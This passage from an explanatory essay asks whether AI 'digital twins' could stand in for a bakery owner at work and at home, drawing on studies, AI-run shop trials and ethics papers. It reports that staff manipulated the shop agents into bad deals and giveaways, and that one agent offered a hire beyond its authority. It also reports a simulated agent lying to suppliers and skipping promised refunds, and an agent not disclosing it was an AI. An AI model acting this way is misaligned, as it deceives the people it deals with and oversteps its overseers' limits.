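*Synthetic Personalities* reports more encouraging results. Its twins draw on the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years, and the best versions reached an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.590. The test questions came from the same survey as the records, so the records probably covered closely related subjects, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately used new material. Adding more records improved the twins, but the gains became smaller. The person's original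 answers also worked better than a written summary, which suggests that the bakery owner should keep her emails in the archive even if someone writes a profile of her.

Researchers don't yet know whether the records lack the person's judgement or the models fail to use it. Ahn and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. Given the same personal records, a simple statistical formula explained 9.0% of the variation around the average answer in the new studies, about twice the language model's 4.4%. But the formula had an advantage, because it could learn from how other participants had answered each question. If the models do fail to use information in the records, stronger ones might use it, and AI companies have released stronger models since these tests.

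### From surveys to business

Survey answers have no consequences, and most of the people in these studies don't run companies. The closest evidence on executives is *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026). Since 2002, a quarterly survey has asked chief financial officers to rate their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. The researchers had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officer of a named company on the date of each survey, then compared its score with the real executive's, for 6,075 answers in total. The model received a company profile, could search the web for information from before that date, and saw up to 12 of the executive's earlier answers.

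The twins matched the executives reasonably well, and the executive's own past answers were the most important information. Without them, the twins' answers in a given quarter varied only about 25% as much as the real executives' answers, because the model gave nearly everyone the same answer. With them, the twins' answers varied 90% as much. The twins' forecasts also helped predict an executive's new answer after the researchers controlled for the previous one, so the twins weren't simply repeating it. The match was weaker when executives forecast their own company's revenue growth.

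This should help a twin with repeated decisions. The bakery owner orders flour every week, so her archive contains dozens of earlier answers to almost the same question. General surveys may therefore underestimate how well a twin would handle her routine orders. The twin would have much less evidence to use if a hotel offered to buy half her bread for a year, because she has never had such an offer.

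Business decisions are harder for a twin than survey questions in other ways too. A survey question lists its options and usually contains everything needed to answer it. The hotel's email would do neither, and the owner might first ring another supplier to ask whether the hotel pays its bills. How well AI agents handle such work is a separate question from whether they handle it as she would. Survey averages also treat every miss alike, whereas she would lose a few sacks of flour over a wrong order and could lose the shop over a wrong contract. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) argues that even in research, realistic behaviour isn't enough to let a twin replace people's answers, and that researchers have to check whether it can do so for each quantity they want to estimate. An owner has at least as much reason to check each type of decision separately.

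### Testing a twin on past decisions

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out office work, describes a test much closer to what an owner needs. The builders hold out some of the person's real decisions from the twin's records, then have the twin make each one using information comparable to what the person had. The survey proposes comparing the twin with an ordinary professional AI agent that has been given the person's preferences. If that agent matches the person's decisions equally well, the twin has captured nothing of their judgement beyond what they could have written in a list of preferences.

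For the bakery, a tester could take 100 of the owner's decisions from the past year, such as orders, refunds, discounts and replies to complaints. The tester would remove each decision from the archive, along with any later message that reveals it, and reconstruct what the owner knew that day. If she refused to give a café credit because of something its manager told her in person, the tester has to add that fact or drop the case. Otherwise the twin's missing information would look like bad judgement. The twin and an ordinary assistant with a page of her preferences would then decide all 100 cases. The owner could also decide some of them again, without looking up what she did, to show how consistent she is.

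A single percentage for how often the twin agrees with the owner would mislead. Suppose the owner reviewed 100 invoices and queried three. A twin that paid every invoice without looking would agree with her 97% of the time but miss all three that mattered. The tester should therefore report results separately for each type of decision and for the times she said no.

The samples are also small. If the twin matches 78 of 100 decisions and the assistant matches 74, the difference could easily be luck. The owner may have turned down only two large contracts in her life and dismissed one employee, which is far too few decisions to test a twin on. The test works best for frequent, low-stakes decisions and reveals very little about rare, high-stakes ones.

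Xu and colleagues suggest this for future research. Large companies have enough past decisions to run such a test, but none of the executives who have praised their own twins has published a result from one.

### When the owner is wrong

A twin that scored perfectly on this test would repeat the owner's mistakes. Xu and colleagues would therefore score agreement with the person separately from the quality of the work. Two analysts may make different but professionally sound forecasts from the same figures, and only one of those forecasts is what a particular analyst would have said. A twin can also predict that analyst's forecast accurately even if the forecast is bad.

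For the survey of early 2020, Graham and colleagues restricted the model behind the finance chiefs' twins to information from before 14 February. The twins stayed as optimistic as in earlier quarters, and so did the executives, who had little warning of the pandemic. The twins matched the executives' outlook, but their forecast was no use to anyone planning for that spring.

A twin's hyper-rationality doesn't reliably correct its owner's errors. If the owner keeps repairing a hopeless oven because she has already spent so much on it, a twin that ignored that spending would serve her better than a faithful one. But when Zhang and Ma tested models for this habit, known as the sunk-cost effect, all but one showed the opposite bias. An owner who wants better decisions than her own would do better to ask for them openly, from an assistant that gives its reasons, than to hope that her twin will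 depart from her views in the right places.

The owner's judgement may also have changed since she wrote much of the archive, and telling the model today's date may not correct for this. When Zhang and Ma gave twins the dates and circumstances of different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, the twins predicted people's answers hardly any better. Her views probably won't change much over a two-week holiday, but the archive may have been out of date before she left.

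A twin most needs to decide as the owner would when the right answer depends on what the owner wants. It is up to a bakery owner whether to keep a slow but loyal baker, or to go on selling bread to a school at a loss, even if an expert would choose differently. But the amount of flour the bakery needs for Saturday doesn't depend on her preferences, so it helps no one if the twin copies her habit of ordering too much.

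The bakery owner could correct the twin before her holiday, for instance by telling it to stop giving the discounts she now regrets. Her past decisions would then no longer be a fair test, because she wants the twin to decide some of those cases differently. The test by Xu and colleagues allows for this, because the person can assess a case afresh. Before she leaves, the owner would go through the old cases again and write down what she would decide now.

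## Can an AI run a business while its owner is away?

A twin that agreed with the bakery owner on every one of those old cases could still forget to order flour for Saturday. To run the bakery for two weeks, it would also have to notice what needs doing, do it on time and keep track of what it has done. The best evidence on whether AI can manage this comes from trials in which companies had an AI agent run a business without imitating any particular owner.

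A twin would probably share many of these agents' weaknesses, because it would run on the same kinds of language model. But the agents in these trials had to build a business from nothing, while the bakery's twin would have the advantage of starting with regular customers, familiar suppliers and years of orders to copy.

### A vending machine at Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They named it Claudius. Its instructions, which the software developer Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money, partly because employees goaded it into selling tungsten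 cubes at a loss. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and better tools. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, and it was instructed to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic, and weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic counts these simple checks among its most effective changes. An owner could write a similar checklist for her twin.

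Adding a manager worked less well. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set targets and ruled on financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which, unlike discounts, cost the shop an item's full price. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

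Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. If an owner uses a second copy of a model to check her twin, it will probably miss some of the same mistakes.

Both agents also remained easy to fool. An engineer proposed a contract fixing the January price of a large quantity of onions, and they were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone. When Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

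Claudius never had access to a payment system, because Anthropic wanted a human to check every purchase. People also stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from awkward situations with customers. The improved profits are therefore weak evidence of how the shop would have done if left unattended for two weeks.

### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs gave its next agent, Luna, much more freedom. The company signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to open a store and make a profit. It chose the stock, prices and opening hours, hired painters, and interviewed and recruited two employees.

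Humans signed the lease and helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna also failed to schedule anyone for opening day, but persuaded one of its new employees to come in at the last minute.

A web page written in Luna's voice, *On Running a Real Business*, lists decisions that no human approved beforehand, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to staff schedules. Luna took other problems, such as a broken checkout tool, to humans it called the Board. An AI agent's account of its own independence isn't the best evidence, and Felix, one of the shop's clerks, described the arrangement differently. He told IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. Luna kept asking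 him to pick up a loose coaster that was actually an electrical cover in the floor. He still called it a "decent manager" because it was flexible when staff needed time off.

The shop has lost money. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, put its early losses at about $13,000. The summary also reported Luna's estimate that the shop needed sales of about $500 a day to break even. In September 2026, five months after the shop opened, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which would explain most of the fall if it came out of that budget. But an SFGate reporter also found that sales were far below the fees for running the language model, which a human manager would not have to pay.

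Luna, the AI that became known in August for firing a worker, recommended the dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to review the case, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months it issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. Andon Labs then told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Humans reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

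Luna reached a defensible decision once someone asked the right question. At the bakery, the person who would normally ask it is on holiday.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm is closer to the bakery's line of business. It opened in April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers.

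Mona was much worse at ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it missed the deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

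Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once old orders fell outside it, Mona could repeat them. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) reports that Mona also works in cycles of about 30 minutes. A problem that comes up between cycles therefore has to wait. A stock list outside the model would help with repeated orders, but it wouldn't prevent other mistakes, such as buying eggs that the cafe can't cook.

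The café took 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Curiosity probably accounted for much of that. By mid-May, Mona had spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget and brought in $5,700, although some of the spending went on setup. The café still wasn't profitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that there were fewer than ten purchases on most days and that the fees for running Mona matched or exceeded the takings on many days.

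One of Mona's decisions may have driven customers away. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), Mona stopped ordering fresh food over the summer because unsold pastries were going to waste. The only thing left to eat was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, and people who came in for lunch walked out. Andon Labs moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but the display case was still empty in November. Kenh14's account is second-hand and gets the café's opening month wrong, so its details may not be exact.

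A faithful twin might have avoided this mistake. The bakery owner's records show that she has bought pastries every week for years and thrown some away. A twin that copied her orders would keep the customers, even if it couldn't explain why the waste was worth it.

Neither shop can fairly show how AI compares with human managers, because nobody ran a similar shop with a human in charge. New cafés often lose money, and Business Today describes a visitor who walked past this one twice before finding it. But even without a comparison, Andon Labs could see that Mona was ordering things the café could not use.

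The amount of human involvement varied between the trials, and none of them removed it.

| Business | Latest result | What humans still decided or did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop, second phase, 2025 | Few loss-making weeks | Checked every purchase, stopped illegal deals, restored the intended chief executive after staff tricked Claudius into naming another |
| San Francisco shop, from April 2026 | No profit; $60,000 of $100,000 left in September | Signed the lease, handled legal matters, employed the staff, prompted and carried out the dismissal |
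| Stockholm café, from April 2026 | No profit by November | Signed the lease, chose the language model, changed the menu when bread ran out |

Petersson says the businesses have no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). That is roughly true of the daily orders at the two shops, but not of the decisions in the table's last column.

More trials may follow. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to AI agents with access to email, a phone, a browser and banking. It is a research preview with a waiting list.

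### Buying and bargaining for someone else

An owner's twin would have to deal with suppliers and customers, some of whom might use AI agents too. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studied simulated markets in which AI agents look for partners on people's behalf, such as employers for workers or nursery places for families. The agents negotiated freely in some markets and submitted their preferences to a central procedure in others.

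One such procedure is deferred acceptance. Each worker applies to their favourite employer, which provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest. Rejected workers apply to their next choice, and an employer can drop someone it has kept if a better applicant applies. When the applications stop, the result is stable, meaning that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got.

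Central procedures generally led to more stable and efficient results than free negotiation. The agents also reported their preferences truthfully far more often than people did in comparable experiments. This honesty is useful in a procedure designed to reward it, but in ordinary haggling it could cost the owner money if the twin told a supplier the highest price the owner would pay.

People may also treat a twin less generously than they treat its owner. Hoshino and colleagues cite an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which 3,552 people playing economic games showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew the other player was a language model. A miller who gives the bakery owner an extra week to pay because he has known her for years might not do the same for her twin.

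An AI agent can also deal dishonestly with suppliers and customers. In a simulated vending business, an agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal and promised customers refunds it never paid, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. If the bakery owner's agent did the same while she was away, her suppliers and customers would think she had lied to them.

### What simulations leave out

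Backlund and Petersson introduced Andon Labs' simulation, Vending-Bench, in a 2025 paper of the same name. Each model started with $500 and had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, finished with about $2,200 on average, against $844 for the single human who played. But its worst run ended below $500, and every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because the model misread a delivery schedule.

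Those breakdowns had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so a larger window may not be enough to fix Mona's ordering problems. However, newer models may also fail for different reasons.

In a 2024 experiment described in *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, Mudassir, Munir and colleagues had 344 students and bank executives run a car company in a game, and gave GPT-4o the same job. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most business measures, but the game's virtual board fired it sooner than the best students. It had coped badly with sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand during the pandemic.

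Both simulations suggest that AI can do well on average and still fail badly in some runs or circumstances, so a good average may not protect an owner who goes away only once. The simulations also leave out much of what happened in the real shops, because the designer decides which events can occur and which actions are available. A player in a car-company game doesn't have to discover that a café has no stove or that an employee is always late. Anthropic set up a real shop partly because simulations expose an agent to fewer surprises.

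### Reliability over two weeks

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. It measures length by how long the task would take a skilled human, and calls the result the model's time horizon. In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for a 50% success rate, but only about 3 hours for 80%. It also warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons longer than 16 hours.

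The 80% figure matters more to an owner, and even 80% reliability is low for a business. If the twin had an independent 80% chance of completing each of five three-hour tasks, it would complete all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). METR's tasks also come mainly from software, where an agent can often test whether its work is correct, but the bakery's twin can't test whether a café manager will accept an apology.

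An agent that completes a task may still have needed human help. Over half of the successful research tasks lasting four to eight hours that OpenAI's agents carried out needed human intervention, according to OpenAI measurements reported by Help Net Security in September 2026. Those agents worked alongside researchers who could step in, but the bakery owner wants a twin because she can't step in herself.

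Small error rates add up over many decisions. Suppose the twin makes 100 decisions while she is away and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

For a 90% chance of a perfect two weeks, each decision would have to be right about 99.9% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

Most owners wouldn't expect a human manager to go two weeks without a mistake. A twin that is 99% reliable would make, on average, one mistake in 100 decisions, and the owner could easily accept that if the result were a few spare sacks of flour. The calculation is a useful warning about long jobs, but it wrongly assumes both that the twin's mistakes in a business are independent of each other and that they are equally serious.

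Mistakes often share a cause. Luna mishandled its employee's late arrivals for months because it had lost track of one policy. Suppose that in each absence the bakery's twin has a 1% chance of misreading the flour price list, which would make all 100 orders wrong, and that it otherwise orders perfectly. It still averages one mistake per absence, but the mistakes are concentrated in one absence out of 100, and the owner returns from that one to a serious loss.

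People can also cause mistakes on purpose. Claudius became reliable with honest customers well before it could resist employees looking for a bargain. A twin might handle 99% of ordinary messages correctly, but someone who finds a request it mishandles can repeat it every day. The owner can learn very little about that risk from the twin's record with honest customers.

Some mistakes cost far more than others. Suppose the twin handles 99 routine orders, where an error costs $50, and one contract, where an error costs $20,000. If its error rate is 1% on both, the expected cost of errors is 99 × 0.01 × $50 = $49.50 for the orders and 0.01 × $20,000 = $200 for the contract. The contract accounts for about 80% of the expected loss, so the owner can remove most of the risk by deciding on the contract herself and leaving the 99 orders to the twin.

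A count of decisions also leaves out the ones the twin never makes. Luna failed to staff the shop on its opening day, and a log of Luna's actions would have had no entry for that failure.

### What an owner could hand over

Xu and colleagues describe two features of delegated work that help distinguish the bakery's tasks. Persistence is whether the AI agent's responsibility ends when it delivers a result or continues as other people respond and new events occur. Openness is how much the agent has to find out for itself because nobody specified it in advance. Running the bakery for two weeks scores high on both, even though much of the work consists of small tasks that don't. Telling a driver which door to use, for example, scores low on both.

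Repeat orders are a reasonable place to start. In its second phase, Claudius reliably found products, priced them sensibly and completed sales with honest customers, and the bakery's twin would have years of similar orders to work from. Mona is the obvious counterexample, but it had no past orders to follow. The bakery could also give its twin a current stock list and a limit on quantities. The head baker knows how much flour the ovens need and would notice a mistaken order for 3,000 rubber gloves.

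The evidence also supports letting a twin answer factual questions, such as those about holiday delivery times, and make small changes to the staff rota. Luna's staff liked its flexibility over time off, but it also left its own opening day unstaffed, so the head baker should see each rota before it takes effect. These tasks suit a twin mainly because someone at the bakery will discover a mistake within a day or so and can correct it cheaply. That reasoning does not cover a promise to supply 400 extra rolls, even in an ordinary reply.

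Letting a twin hire or dismiss staff is harder to justify. Luna and Mona could advertise jobs and interview applicants, but Luna did not always tell candidates that it was an AI. Andon Labs legally employs Luna's staff on guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The bakery has no such company to employ its staff. Its owner can also put off most hiring until she gets back, so delegating it is not worth the risk, even if the twin would probably choose well.

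None of the real shops reported a serious crisis, such as a fire or a customer with food poisoning, so nobody knows how their agents would have handled one. GPT-4o's performance in the car-company game isn't encouraging, though much better models now exist. A crisis also usually needs someone on the premises, so the head baker would be a better choice than the twin.

The onion contract was an example of a new commitment. Cash found it "brilliant" and began looking for suppliers, and a twin could not have learned to avoid it from an archive of ordinary orders. If the bakery's usual mill runs out of flour, the twin could compare prices at other mills and prepare an order, but only the owner should accept a new supplier's terms.

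## Which family duties could a twin take on?

Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist who spent a year travelling for work, built a chatbot of herself for her 15-year-old son. It is the clearest public example of a family twin, and she described it to Business Insider in August 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *Mom's AI Clone Was Used Against Her* (2026), it was a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with instructions and files. Baldeo gave it screenshots of her texts with her son and documents about her values and family rules, and encouraged him to ask it for advice.

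Baldeo's son asked the chatbot how to persuade his real mother to let him go to a coffee shop in Chicago. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the answer began, "Your mom very much values new experiences." The advice evidently worked, because Baldeo said afterwards that she had been "manipulated by my own reasoning". Tech Times UK writes that the experiment backfired, but Baldeo decided that her son had found a clever use for the chatbot, though not the one she intended.

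A twin exposes its principal's reasoning to anyone who can question it, and those people have their own purposes. Baldeo's son had known her for fifteen years and could probably have guessed that she likes new experiences, but a flour supplier who has never met the bakery owner could learn much more by asking her twin what usually makes her accept a price rise.

Telling the twin to refuse such questions would help only a little. The son could ask for permission in several versions, such as going alone, going with a friend, or going with a friend and coming home by four. Each is the kind of request the twin is meant to answer. Once the twin accepted one, he would take that version to his mother. A babysitter might give away the same information, but would probably get tired of the questions and mention them to the mother.

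Richard Skellett's twin at Bloor also covers family matters and personal administration, which it keeps in separate compartments that his colleagues can't open. Other households, such as Jesse Genet's in 2026, use ordinary AI agents that don't imitate anyone. A family needs a twin only for duties that call for a particular person's judgement or manner, and there may be few of those.

### Five kinds of duty

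Suppose the bakery owner has a seven-year-old daughter and a fifteen-year-old son, who stay at home with their father during her two weeks away. Her usual duties to them fall into five kinds.

| Duty | Example | What the family needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical work | Booking the dentist | An appointment |
| Advice | Helping the son decide whether to drop chemistry | A sound answer, and sometimes a person who cares about it |
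| Permission | Deciding whether he may go to a party | A judgement from someone who will answer for it |
| Supervision | Watching the daughter in the bath | A capable person close enough to act |
| Presence | Hearing about the daughter's day at bedtime | Her mother's attention |

Clerical work is the easiest to hand over, because a dentist's appointment is just as good whoever books it. Mothers already use ChatGPT for schedules and meal plans, according to NDTV's *Mothers Say AI Is Doing What Many Dads Don't*, which summarises WIRED's reporting. But this work hardly needs a twin, because the owner's preferences, such as which dentist her daughter tolerates, would fit on a page. Some forms also need the signature of a parent or of someone with a power of attorney or similar document. NDTV mentions critics who ask why women should learn new tools for work that men could share. In the bakery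 owner's household, for example, the children's father could book the dentist.

Advice is harder to classify. An ordinary chatbot can explain a chemistry problem, but the son may want to know what his mother thinks about his dropping chemistry. The survey twins were bad at reproducing people's views on specific questions like this. The twin will also guess when the mother's records don't cover a topic. LoCascio, whose company, Eternos, builds AI twins, told Kushner, "We can't have it hallucinate." The son may not be able to tell a guess from his mother's opinion, and he could act on the guess before she gets home.

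A child who asks for advice may also be telling a parent that something is wrong. If the son asks how to deal with boys who keep taking his phone, the twin might give him a sensible answer, but his mother would have rung the school. He needs an adult to know about the problem as much as he needs advice, so the twin should tell him to speak to his father.

Permission looks like a simple yes or no, but it is a commitment whenever the child can act on it before anyone corrects the mistake. A twin can safely repeat a rule that the mother has already made, such as being home by ten on school nights. It is much less safe for it to decide new cases, because a child can keep asking. Suppose the twin wrongly says yes to 5% of the ways the son might phrase a request. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one wrong yes in ten attempts would be

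1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, but the true figure could be higher because a determined teenager would learn from each refusal. The mother could make the twin's first answer final, although the son could still argue that his second request was a different one. He could also ask the twin after his father has said no. If the twin said yes, the father would have to overrule something that sounds like his wife. New requests should therefore go to the father, who is at home and will be waiting up for his son.

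Supervision, like clerical work, matters for its result, so a parent doesn't have to provide it personally. A babysitter can keep a child safe in the bath. Because a twin has no hands, it can't do this even if it sounds like the child's mother. Software can monitor a camera feed or track a phone and raise an alarm, but it may make the family less safe if a parent leaves the room believing the twin is watching.

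A twin is least able to take over the duty of being present. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that ChatGPT could make children a podcast for the drive to school, with news of that day's football match or a coming birthday. The Financial Times columnist Robert Shrimsley, in *Can AI improve my parenting?*, called the idea of giving up conversation with a child "so entirely bonkers". He had cherished walking his own children to school. But he was happy for AI to manage a diary of playdates, and admitted using a Baby Mozart DVD to get half an hour's peace. His objection is reasonable because he accepts that parents can take a rest, and objects only to giving up conversations that are valuable because the parent takes part.

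A twin might give the daughter kind and sensible replies at bedtime, but her mother would not be listening. Before she leaves, the mother could instead record herself reading ten stories. This is easy to do and doesn't require a twin to guess what she would say, and she would have spent the time reading for her daughter.

### Does a copy make a parent less scarce?

Philosophers have argued about whether copies like these change the value of the person copied. In *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm distinguish two ways in which a person is scarce. People are instrumentally scarce because they can't serve many purposes at once or keep serving them indefinitely. They are intrinsically scarce because each is a particular person with their own experiences, so even an identical conjoined twin who saw nearly everything you saw could not replace you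 if you died.

They argue that digital duplicates may reduce instrumental scarcity to some extent, but do not reduce intrinsic scarcity and may even heighten it. The bakery owner's twin could help her son with chemistry while she slept, but her children would still have only one mother. If the twin were always available, an hour with their mother might seem more special to them.

Lundgren's *There is No Scarcity Problem* (2024) rejects the claim that duplicates make a person less valuable by making them less scarce, and finds no support for it in Danaher and Nyholm's argument. Sweeney's *Avatars and the value of human uniqueness* agrees that avatars can't make people less scarce, but argues that using them can still undermine the value of human uniqueness. Sweeney's worry seems more relevant to a family. The daughter will always have only one mother, but the adults might start treating her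 mother's company as a service that something else can provide.

Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) consider how duplicates affect relationships in *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*. People can keep up only so many relationships, and each one needs time and emotional effort to have any depth. A duplicate can increase the number of conversations people have with some version of a person. It can't directly deepen a relationship, because the intrinsic value of a close relationship depends on both people experiencing it, usually in ways that leave them with shared memories.

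If the daughter tells the twin about losing a tooth, her mother won't remember that conversation. The twin could send the mother a summary so that she can ask about the tooth on the phone, but her daughter would still have had the first conversation with software.

Voinea and colleagues also point out that duplicates might help close relationships indirectly, by taking over routine exchanges so that the person has more time and energy for the people who matter most. This suggests that the bakery owner's twin might help her family most by replying to cafés, so that she can ring home without checking her email first.

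### Five conditions for using a duplicate

Danaher and Nyholm also proposed a set of conditions in 2024 that would make a duplicate permissible. They called it the Minimally Viable Permissibility Principle and meant it to be acceptable to people with very different moral views. It has five parts:

- The person copied gives informed consent to the duplicate and to its continued use.
- The duplicate does at least some good.
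- People who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
- Somebody takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
- The situation doesn't call for the real person.

Meeting all five conditions makes a use permissible, but not necessarily a good idea. A use that fails one might still be acceptable for other reasons. Danaher and Nyholm expect the fourth condition to be the hardest to meet, because anyone who gets hold of a digital copy can duplicate it and use it elsewhere.

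Baldeo's twin meets this standard fairly well. She made it herself, her son got some use from it, and he knew what it was. A question about a coffee shop doesn't obviously require his mother in person either. The bedtime conversation would fail the fifth condition. Danaher and Nyholm give a similar example, in which someone too busy to talk to their spouse each evening sends a duplicate to do it. The spouse gets someone to talk to, but loses the sign of care that comes from their partner choosing to listen.

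One objection is that the meaning of sending a substitute depends on custom. Some people would find it disrespectful to pay strangers to mourn at a parent's funeral, but in modern Taiwan it can be a mark of respect. Danaher and Nyholm accept that attitudes towards duplicates may change in the same way, or may harden against them. A family might therefore come to see a twin that talks to a daughter at bedtime as a charming gift from her absent mother. But a change of custom would affect only whether the daughter felt insulted or neglected, and her mother would still have no memory of the conversation.

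*Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) argues for treating duplicates as tools for particular contexts and judging each use by its possible harm and whether it is proportionate. Under this approach, parents who are happy for a twin to explain the house rules would still have to decide separately whether it should comfort a crying child.

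### When the alternative is no contact

The best argument for a family twin is that the real person may not be available at all. Voinea and colleagues imagine a lonely grandparent in another country whose grandchild can seldom visit. Between video calls, the grandparent talks to the grandchild's twin, which sends the grandchild a record or summary of their conversations. They admit this may not be ideal, but say it "could be better than some alternatives". The case might be even stronger for a sailor on a submarine or a parent in intensive care, who may be unable to call home for weeks.

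*Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* similarly defends twins as a way to continue parts of a close relationship. It argues that people can have good reason to value this whether or not they regard the twin as an extension of the person. The argument is most persuasive after a death, when relatives can no longer talk to the person directly.

The bakery owner does have that option, because she can arrange to call home at seven every evening even if she is slow to answer when the mill rings. For her, the twin has to be better than a ten-minute call, or at least useful in the hours between calls. The twin could also make the calls less frequent. If she knows that her daughter has already "talked to Mum", she may find it easier to skip an evening when dinner runs late. Nobody knows how often that would happen, but she could guard against it by fixing the times of the calls before she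 sets up the twin.

### Whose messages are they?

The first of Danaher and Nyholm's conditions protects the person being copied, but a family twin also uses other people's words. Baldeo uploaded text conversations, and her son had written half of them. Neither Landymore nor Tech Times UK mentions whether she asked him first.

This problem is worse for family twins than for most business ones. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a task-specific twin, which might need only someone's academic papers, from a relational twin, which recreates a person within a particular relationship. A relational twin draws on text messages, private emails, voice messages and journals. These contain other people's secrets, such as a husband's worries about his job or a sister's account of her divorce.

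How a relational twin behaves also depends on which relationship supplied the data. A grandfather's twin built from his messages to a grandchild would differ from one built from his conversations with drinking companions. Builders could combine both sets of data, but Voinea and colleagues warn that the resulting twin might struggle to keep the roles apart. They give the example of a grandmother's twin that answers her grandchildren the way she used to talk to her lovers.

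Skellett's compartments are a sensible start, but they only keep his colleagues out of family matters. The bakery owner would also need divisions within the family, because her son could ask her twin what she had told his father about his school report. If the twin uses retrieval, the builder can stop it from searching the couple's messages when the son asks. An instruction to keep a secret is weaker, because the secret is still in the prompt and the son can keep trying to get it out. If the twin has been fine-tuned on the whole archive, nobody can neatly separate one relative's messages from another's. Bonagiri and colleagues similarly argue that family members shouldn't be able to see a twin's output merely because the twin exists.

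Partners may disagree about whether to record at all. Landymore reports that Business Insider spoke to a couple considering Omi, a wearable device that listens throughout the day. Its Parent Whisperer feature records and summarises parents' conversations with their children. The father was keen, but the mother was sceptical. If he wore it at home, it would record her too, so one parent's consent is not enough.

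Children's consent is harder still. A seven-year-old can't understand what it means to put her messages into an AI system, so a parent would normally decide for her. But here the parent deciding is also the one who wants the twin, so the father should have real power to refuse. The fifteen-year-old is old enough to decide for himself, and he should be able to change his mind later, which is another reason not to fine-tune the twin on his messages.

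The son should also know who will read his conversations with the twin. If his mother reads them all, the twin becomes a way to monitor him. If nobody reads them, he might tell the twin about something dangerous without any adult finding out. Either arrangement is unfair if he expects the other. Ladjevardian's twin gave a false answer about privacy, so the parents should explain the arrangement themselves before he starts using the twin.

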